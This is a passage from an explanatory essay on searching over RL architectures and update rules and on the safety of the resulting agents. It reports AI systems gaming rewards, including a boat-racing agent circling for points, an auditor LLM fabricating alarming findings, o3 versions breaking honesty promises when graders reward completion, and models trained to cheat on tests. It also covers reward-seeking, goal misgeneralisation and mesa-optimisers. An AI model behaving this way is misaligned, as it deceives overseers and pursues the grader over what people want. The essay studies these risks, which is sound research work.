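1. Every agent plays, and its experience goes into a store that all the agents share.
2. The program fills the next generation with copies of agents that did well.
3. It makes at most one kind of random change to each copy, such as adding neurons, changing the learning rates or adding noise to the weights.
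4. Each agent trains on experience from the shared store.

In SEARL, an agent keeps its trained weights when its network grows. On five simulated robots, SEARL reached the same reward as random search or an existing evolutionary method in as little as a tenth of the steps. It adjusts the learning rates but not the form of the update rule, and it works on one task at a time. It is therefore meta-learning only in the broad sense that Hospedales and colleagues warned about.

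*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) left far more to the search but did not use RL. Evolution started from programs with three empty functions, one each for setting up the memory, making a prediction and learning from the answer. It could fill them using about 60 kinds of simple operation, such as adding two vectors, and had to discover networks and gradients from these. On two-class problems from CIFAR-10, the best program scored 84.1%, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total computation. The search space had no convolutions, so the search could not produce modern image networks.

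More recent systems still leave some part to people. *An Integrated Approach to Neural Architecture Search for Deep Q-Networks* (Rahmani, Tayefi and colleagues, 2025) uses a controller to switch an agent between 27 possible networks as it trains. The agent, NAS-DQN, beat three fixed networks and a controller that chose at random, but was tested only on one pendulum task, with three runs per method. In *EVOM* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2026), an LLM writes the two networks that PPO trains, one to choose actions and one to predict returns. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, an LLM instead rewrites the update rule while the architecture stays fixed. Karpathy's *autoresearch* agent can change both, but for a model that only predicts text.

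| System | What the search chooses | Tasks | Result against baseline | Scale of search | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez Robles and Vanschoren | Layers of an image network | 3 image datasets, then 2 new ones | Aircraft: 50.1%, against 30.9% for a shortened VGG19 | 26 days on 1 GPU | Search space, training recipe, datasets |
| Elsken and colleagues (MetaNAS) | Architecture and starting weights | Recognising objects from a few photographs | 54.9%, against 48.2% for a hand-made network | About 1 week on 1 GPU | Update rule, search space, tasks |
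| Miao and colleagues (RL-DARTS) | Cells of the agent's image network | 16 ProcGen games | 0.709, against 0.708 for a hand-made network | About 3 times ordinary training | RL algorithm, outer skeleton, games |
| Franke and colleagues (SEARL) | Network size, activation function, learning rates | 5 simulated robots | Up to 10 times fewer steps than random search | 20 agents, 2 million steps | RL algorithm, tasks |
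| Real and colleagues (AutoML-Zero) | The whole learning program | Two-class image problems | 84.1%, against 82.2% for a two-layer network | 10,000 processes for 5 days | Basic operations, tasks |
| Rahmani and colleagues (NAS-DQN) | Layers, width, activation function | 1 pendulum | Better than 3 fixed networks and random choice | 2,000 episodes, 3 runs | RL algorithm, list of designs, task |
| Zhang and colleagues (EVOM) | The agent's two networks | 2 simulated robots | 4,652 against 2,517, and 5,381 against 1,691, for a standard PPO network | 336 short training runs | RL algorithm, tasks |

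### How architecture and reinforcement learning affect each other

A combined search is worth the extra compute only if the best choice for one part depends on the others, as it often does in RL.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues trained agents with up to 1,024 layers, compared with the two to five used in most RL research. Without any reward from the task, the agents learned to recognise which later situations an action tends to lead to, and used this to reach goals they were given. This kind of learning resembles ordinary classification. Extra depth improved results by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. A simulated humanoid with four layers threw itself towards its goal, while one with 16 layers walked there. The deep networks also needed normalisation and shortcut connections between layers. Extra depth did little for agents trained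 with more common RL algorithms, so an architecture search built on one of those algorithms would probably have rejected the deep networks.

Batch normalisation, a standard part of many image networks, is a similar case. It often destabilised agents that learn to predict returns. In 2024 Aditya Bhatt and colleagues published CrossQ, which drops the slowly changing copy of the network that these agents normally use to set their targets. Without that copy, batch normalisation worked and made learning faster. A search that kept either the usual update rule or the usual architecture would have missed this.

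Miao and colleagues explain why methods for designing image networks can go wrong in RL. In image recognition, a lower error on new images usually means more correct answers. In RL the agent collects its own data, so an agent that never finds the goal can reach an error near zero by learning to predict its uneventful experience. The training error also includes terms that don't matter in the end, such as mistakes in predicted returns. DARTS adjusts the architecture to reduce this error, so it may choose a network that fits poor data well.

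An agent's architecture also affects how well it plays new levels of a game. Miao and colleagues trained a hand-designed network on 200 levels of the ProcGen game Dodgeball. With filters 3 pixels wide, it scored 12.1 on those levels and 10.2 on new ones. With filters 5 pixels wide, it scored 9.8 and 5.9.

All 100 random cells tested in two games did worse than both the hand-made network and RL-DARTS. In the search spaces usually used for image recognition, by contrast, random cells do nearly as well as searched ones. A bad design may hurt performance more in RL, but part of the difference could come from the RL-DARTS search space, which let a cell combine filters and activation functions freely and so contained many more bad designs.

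### The cost of nesting one search inside another

The most thorough way to combine the methods would be to discover a new update rule for every architecture. DiscoRL and ASI-ARCH give an idea of what that would cost. The search for DiscoRL's best rule took about three agent lifetimes on each of 57 Atari games, and ASI-ARCH tried 1,773 architectures. Multiplying these gives

$$3 \times 57 \times 1{,}773 = 303{,}183 \ \text{lifetimes},$$

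or about 60 trillion steps of play. Most of this cost comes from trying every architecture on every game. Even with a fixed update rule, one lifetime per game would add up to 101,061 lifetimes, so discovering the rules as well only triples the amount of experience.

For agents of this size, a very rich company could afford to search for a separate update rule for every architecture. Repeating the search for Disco103 (2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours) for each of 1,773 architectures would take about 218 million core-hours, or 100,000 cores for three months. The same plan would be unaffordable for large language models. If one full training run costs $100 million, testing each architecture once would cost $177 billion, not including the search for update rules.

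Every practical system therefore takes a shortcut. MetaNAS and RL-DARTS use weight sharing, which assumes that the shared network learns well and that its scores identify the best parts. In one Dodgeball run that Miao and colleagues report, the shared network did not learn well, and the search chose a cell with too many tanh functions, which can block the learning signal. A new agent with that cell failed to learn at all.

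SEARL and NAS-DQN change the architecture during training, so they don't have to start over from scratch. SEARL used two million steps in total, whereas random search used 20 million to train 20 agents separately. SEARL mainly saves experience, since each of its 20 agents still made a million updates to its weights. This approach depends on old weights remaining useful in a new network and on the agents that are ahead now staying ahead later. It also makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

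A third option is to search with small networks or short runs and hope that the winners also do well at full scale. EVOM trained each candidate for 100,000 steps instead of five million, which reduced the search from about 1.7 billion steps to 34 million. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that short runs may favour networks that learn quickly and then stop improving. This may have happened in their own baseline, where they had the LLM propose designs independently and kept the best one. After full training, that network scored 988 on the four-legged Ant, with hardly any variation between runs. The Ant gets about one point per step just for staying upright, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so these agents had probably learned to stand still.

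Doubling EVOM's population from 16 to 32 also made the results worse. A larger population gives a mediocre design more chances to get a lucky score, and each score came from only three episodes. EVOM's final networks still did much better than the standard one, but the comparison favors EVOM because its search used almost seven times as much experience as one full training run, and the standard network got no comparable tuning.

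AutoML-Zero is a more encouraging case. Its search used images compressed to between 8 and 256 numbers, but the best program also worked on the full images of 3,072 numbers and still beat the two-layer network on three other image datasets. However, an evolved program might calculate its learning rate from a formula that happened to give a good value on the small problems and a bad one elsewhere, so Real and colleagues had to find such formulas by hand and replace them with numbers they could tune.

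### Would the search need as much computation as evolution?

A broader objection is that a search for general intelligence might have to repeat much of evolution's work. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the size of that work in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She assumed that the typical animal since the first neurons had a brain like a tiny worm's. With about 10^21 such animals alive at any time, 10^4 operations per second in each brain, and somewhat more than 10^16 seconds, the total is roughly

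$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 10^{16} = 10^{41} \ \text{operations}.$$

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computation in AI, estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The estimated total for evolution is 200 trillion times as large. If the largest training runs grew fourfold every year, they would reach that total in about 24 years. The total excludes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Cotra gave the evolution estimate only a tenth of the weight in her forecast and treated it as closer to an upper limit than to a likely requirement.

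There are good reasons to expect an engineered search to be far more efficient than evolution. Evolution selected for having offspring, and intelligence only sometimes helped with that. Animals also cannot pass on what they learn through their genes, whereas copies of an agent in SEARL inherit its trained weights. A meta-gradient indicates how to adjust every weight of an update rule at once, while a mutation is random. But nobody knows how much more efficient an engineered search would be, and some of evolution's apparent waste, such as keeping many different species alive, may have been necessary.

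AutoML-Zero shows how much computation a search can need when it starts from almost nothing. Each process could check 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second, so a run with 10,000 processes would check roughly 10^13 programs in five days. The search produced a method slightly better than a two-layer network. ASI-ARCH, which built on human research, improved a much more advanced design with far fewer experiments.

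The objection is therefore much weaker against searches that build on existing models. The AI systems of 2026 reached their present abilities with far less computation than 10^41 operations. But they rely on human designs and data, so their success is little evidence of how much computation Clune's original plan to start from simple ingredients would need. Cotra's figure is still a good reason for caution about that plan.

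### An experiment to measure what the combination adds

Testing each method separately cannot establish whether they need one another. A better experiment would switch each part on and off. Suppose S_0 is an agent's score with a hand-made architecture and update rule, S_A its score with a searched architecture, S_M with a learned update rule, and S_AM with both. The benefit of combining them, beyond what each adds alone, is

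$$I = S_{AM} - S_A - S_M + S_0 .$$

If a system scored 50 with neither method, 54 with the first alone, 57 with the second alone and 66 with both, the separate gains would be 4 and 7 points. The combined gain would be 16 points, which is 5 more than their sum, so the interaction term *I* would be 5. A negative *I* would mean that the two methods' gains partly overlap.

Clune's third pillar, generated tasks, would also be switched on or off, giving eight versions in all. RL would stay on throughout, although a separate comparison could replace it with imitation of recorded play. Each version should get the same total computation, including any used for searching. Where a search is switched off, the researchers should put the saved computation into a larger network or longer training, as supporters of scaling recommend. The test tasks should be ones that no version has trained on, preferably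 chosen by another team.

With five runs of each version, the experiment would need 40 searches. If each were as large as the search for Disco103, they would take 100 days on the same 2,048 cores, plus testing time. That is a lot of computing for a university but not for a leading AI company.

SEARL's ablation study is the closest published experiment on RL agents. Franke and colleagues removed one feature at a time and ran each version five times. Removing the shared store of experience did the most harm. The value of adapting the architecture or the learning rates depended on the task, since fixing the architecture worsened results on the HalfCheetah robot but improved them on Walker2D, and fixing the learning rates did the opposite. But the fixed network had 400 and 300 neurons in its two layers, a size already known to work well, so the version without architecture search still benefited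 from earlier tuning. The study also didn't switch off architecture search and learning-rate adaptation together, so its results can't be used to calculate I, and it tested agents on the same tasks they had trained on.

*DiscoGen* (2026), a newer benchmark, may make the full experiment easier. It generates problems in which the goal is to discover a machine-learning algorithm. It reports separate results for the "Single Edit" and "All Edit" settings, and for training and test problems. If the settings differ in how many parts of an algorithm may change, as their names suggest, researchers could use them to compare improving one part with improving several. They would still have to give every approach the same amount of computation and include a hand-made agent that uses its whole share for a larger network or longer training.

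## Can the goals that result be known and chosen?

An outer loop keeps the architectures and update rules whose agents score well, regardless of why they do. The main safety objection to the combined approach is that these agents may pursue something other than what people meant the reward to encourage.

This can happen in two ways. People may write a reward that differs from what they want, and an agent that exploits the difference is reward hacking. In the racing game, a driver does this if it reaches the finish by cutting across the grass. Or the reward may be right, but the agent learns to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, a driver may learn to follow a red kerb because the kerb led to the finish on every training track. People may not notice until the driver meets a track where the kerb leads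 somewhere else.

### Reward hacking

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. Its boat crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average about 20% more than human players.

Rewards for language models have similar flaws. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an LLM to investigate other models and find hidden behaviours. They first tried two rewards, one based on how concerning the findings looked and an all-or-nothing one for investigations of models with a planted behaviour. The auditor exploited both by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of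 the same model was harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare.

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is to find a flaw in the reward. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets a perfect score, a search of 20 candidates has a 2% chance of including one, while a search of 2,000 has an 86% chance. A search that includes one will select it over every candidate that doesn't exploit the flaw. ASI-ARCH's rule of discarding networks with suspiciously low error guarded against one flaw its designers had foreseen.

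### Learned optimisers

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches through possible actions or plans for the ones that score highest on some internal objective. They called the training process the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser.

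The base objective is the reward or error that training uses. The mesa-objective is what the network's own search aims at, and nobody sets it directly. Training adjusts the weights in response to behaviour, so it doesn't rule out any mesa-objective that produces good behaviour on the training tasks. One of the paper's examples is a cleaning robot that aims to maximise the dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans the floor as long as that is the easiest place to find dust, but in a house with potted plants it might vacuum up the soil.

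Hubinger and colleagues also explained why varied tasks might make learned optimisers more likely. Suppose the base optimiser can do a total amount of work P, and each of N kinds of task needs a different policy. If it spends x on building a general optimiser into the network and divides the rest among the tasks, each task benefits by

$$\frac{P - x}{N} + f(x),$$

where f(x) is what the built-in optimiser contributes to every task. Take P = 100 and f(x) = √x. With 2 kinds of task, the best choice is to spend 1 unit on the general optimiser. With 10 kinds it is 25 units, and with 20 or more it is all 100. The choice of f is arbitrary, but the reasoning holds more widely: work on a general ability pays off in every task, while work on a specific habit pays off in one.

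It is still unclear how much internal search today's networks do. But an agent can learn the wrong goal without internal search, because a simple habit can also fit the training tasks and fail elsewhere.

### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a ProcGen game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level.

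The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still moved skilfully through the levels, but they tended to miss the coin and run to the end. More practice of the same kind would probably not have helped. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and still learned the wrong goal.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose the coin lies somewhere other than the end in a share ρ of the training levels, and an agent heading for the wall happens to touch it in a fraction c of those. An agent that seeks the coin and is equally skilful earns 10 points per level, while the wall-seeker earns

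$$10\,\big[(1 - \rho) + \rho c\big].$$

If ρ is zero, both earn 10, so the reward favours neither goal. If ρ is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the wall-seeker earns 9.5, so training starts to favour the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that agents misgeneralised less often as the share of levels with randomly placed coins increased. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

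That remedy requires somebody to realise that the agent might confuse the coin with the wall. The ACE agent in *CoinRun* corrected its goal with less help. It kept training in levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward there, and learned to go for the coin. But CoinRun has two obvious candidate goals, and a general learner would face far more.

When several goals fit the training tasks equally well, the agent's architecture and update rule help determine which one it learns. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used over 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and also found that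 salient features play an important part in which goals agents learn. An outer search that changes the architecture or the update rule may therefore change what agents pursue, even when every candidate earns the same reward in training.

### Clune's own concerns

Clune considered AI-GAs more dangerous than the manual path partly because he expected them to produce complex machines whose inner workings nobody understood. He also expected different runs to produce very different minds, including "alien cultures", and counted this as a scientific benefit. But if runs differ that much, safety tests on one run's product reveal little about the next run's.

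He also worried that capability might arrive suddenly. On the manual path, researchers add one part at a time and can watch the system improve. An AI-GA might show little progress for years and then, once its ingredients were right, improve quickly without further human discoveries. The LLMs of 2026 have improved in steps that outsiders can follow from one release to the next, but they did not come from an AI-GA, so this is weak evidence against his concern.

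Clune's third concern was the worlds where the agents would learn. If simulated agents compete for resources, the search may favour those that deceive or attack their rivals, as evolution sometimes did. A designer could choose worlds that reward cooperation instead, but Clune's plan leaves much of that choice to an environment generator.

Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman developed these concerns in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They asked how far people could steer an open-ended search without losing its creativity, and proposed research questions rather than a solution. Such a search is useful because it produces things its designers did not foresee, but this also makes it hard to control. Tight restrictions make its products more predictable but may exclude the inventions people wanted. No single round of safety testing would be enough, because the search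 would keep producing new kinds of agent.

### Do language models aim at the grader's approval?

In RL for language models, a program or model called the grader scores each answer. A model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that merely has habits that happen to earn reward is not a reward-seeker under this definition.

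Their method has four steps:

1. An LLM writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model on these documents, so that it absorbs the preferences as facts.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
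4. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The documents need to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that then changed its behaviour might have been trying to please its users rather than the grader.

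If R_1 is the rate of the behaviour when the grader prefers it and R_2 the rate when the grader prefers the opposite, the result is the gap in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2},$$

which stays meaningful when the rates are close to 0 or 1. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please one known party, such as users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

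They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of o3's RL run | Promise broken when the grader rewards completing the task | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
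| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version broke its promises at close to the 87% rate even before it had read any documents. Beliefs that favoured honesty made it honest, so the result mainly shows that its honesty had come to depend on the grader, rather than that the documents had corrupted it.

The team also tested neutral choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, grew during the RL run. The results changed little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties. Reward hacking also strengthened the tendency. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

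These results come from unreleased versions of one model family and from one model deliberately trained to cheat, mostly on programming. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL on problems with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This may be because Olmo 3 had too little RL or too little knowledge of how such training works, or o3's training may have been unusual. Reward-seeking can grow during RL, but there is no good evidence that it always does.

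### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Nobody has to reward a trait for RL to spread it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose a share ρ of a model's attempts show some trait. In simplified form, the change in that share during a training step is proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward,

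$$\text{Cov}(\text{trait}, r) = \rho\,(1 - \rho)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards of attempts with and without the trait. If 10% of attempts mention the grader, and these succeed 70% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018. If only 1% mention it, the covariance is about a ninth as large, and if none do, it is zero. In a small simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait that was correlated with quality spread, although it had no effect on the reward. Traits with a negative correlation declined.

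Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it on several models and RL set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

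If a million training attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 100,000 attempts of practice. If they are spread over 10,000 environments, each such habit gets only 100. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every environment, so a model can practise it throughout training. Hubinger and colleagues applied the same reasoning to learned optimisers.

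*Physics of RL* explores the idea in a toy model. In each environment i, the model reasons about reward with probability ρ_i and relies on local skills otherwise, so its expected reward is

$$J_i = \rho_i\, k_i + (1 - \rho_i)\, \ell_i ,$$

where k_i is how well it does by reasoning about reward and ℓ_i how well it does without. Training improves both kinds of skill. It pushes ρ_i up while k_i is larger than ℓ_i and down once ℓ_i is ahead, so reward-seeking fades if local skills overtake it early. Progress in one environment partly carries over to others, so with more environments reward-seeking has a better chance of spreading before that happens. The simulations ran with up to 10,000 environments. Above a critical number of environments, reward-seeking took over even if it had been very rare at first, and the rarer it was, the higher this number had to be.

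The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average from the start and that it carries over at least as well as local skills do. The post calls several of its other simplifications unrealistic, such as treating every attempt as either reward-seeking or not. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and is harmless. Varied training should favour all kinds of useful general skills, and it is uncertain how much of the benefit would go to reward-seeking.

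The prediction matters for the combined approach because varied tasks are also supposed to make a learner general. AdA improved with a larger pool of tasks, DiscoRL's rule improved with more environments, and Clune wanted an algorithm to generate endless tasks. Van der Weij and colleagues' prediction is compatible with the coin experiments, even though the experiments suggest that variety makes goals safer and the prediction suggests the opposite. The wall-seeker loses reward when the coin is moved, but no change of task does the same to a competent reward-seeker, because it adapts to whatever the grader rewards. Variety can thus eliminate accidental goals and leave two that fit every task, the intended goal and reward itself, and a learner that seeks reward scores higher than one with the intended goal wherever the grader makes mistakes.

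Meta-RL methods such as RL² feed the agent its latest reward and train it to use that reward to work out what the task is. These agents are meant to adapt through sensitivity to reward, which is an unwanted side effect in a language model. This is harmless while the reward in each new task is well chosen, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend on whoever or whatever supplies the reward.

### Testing and training goals

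One reply to the objection is that people can train goals as well as abilities. The best evidence for this comes from Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote scoring criteria for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had an LLM create realistic conversations to test those traits. They trained one model on a mix of 5% this material and 95% ordinary RL data, and a second on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation for each.

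The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on 3. In a stricter test, all the special conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 evaluations in other areas, including tests for reward hacking in programming and for deception. It also kept more of its good behaviour after further training on harmful medical answers.

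In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on two other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models have less room to improve.

Good behaviour on tests does not show what a model's goals are. Højmark and colleagues note that a reward-seeker could do very well on alignment evaluations, and that further training might only teach it what the graders of those evaluations want. Their method could help check whether the training used by Jagadeesh and colleagues had this effect. The model's behaviour should depend less on its beliefs about the grader if the training changed its goals, and as much as before if the training taught it to please graders. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

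Reading a model's reasoning is of limited help in identifying its goals. Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32% of the records from their tests of o3, but actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. Automated investigators can also test behaviour directly. After Rosu and Wang changed the reward, their small auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. The auditor trained on behaviours that researchers had planted through written instructions, but it could also find some that others had trained into a model. Goals that form unplanned during RL may be harder to recognise, since nobody knows in advance what to look for.

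### Safety criteria and readable code

Another reply is to make safety part of the search. Instead of choosing the architecture *a* and update rule η with the highest return J, a search could solve

$$\max_{a,\,\eta}\ J(a, \eta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(a, \eta) \le h ,$$

where H is how often the resulting agents do something harmful and h is the highest acceptable rate. Puzzle handles limits on time and memory in much the same way. But a computer can measure memory exactly, while it can only estimate H from tests. Suppose all of 2,000 candidates misbehave 1% of the time and each takes 300 tests. About 98 of them will have a perfect record by luck, and the search will pick the best performer among them. Fresh tests on the winner would reduce this problem, but they would not reveal a kind of harm that none of the tests covered. No published search for architectures or update rules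 appears to have used such a criterion and shown that the agents' goals improved, so this reply is still a proposal.

Supporters of LLM-based search can also argue that written code is easier to inspect than a learned network, which is true of the update rule itself. Co-Reyes and colleagues could see that one of their evolved formulas penalised high predictions, whereas nobody can read the weights of DiscoRL's meta-network in the same way. An engineer could check a written rule for an obvious fault, such as a reward for the wrong event.

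A readable learning rule can still produce an agent with an unknown goal. Langosco and colleagues trained their coin agents with PPO, which people had designed and understood, but no one could have predicted from its formulas that the agents would run to the wall. Self-modifying agents such as those in *Hyperagents* have the same limitation, since people can read the code that the agents rewrite but not the frozen LLM that runs it. Readable code makes the search easier to check, but people still have to test the goals of the networks that the search produces.
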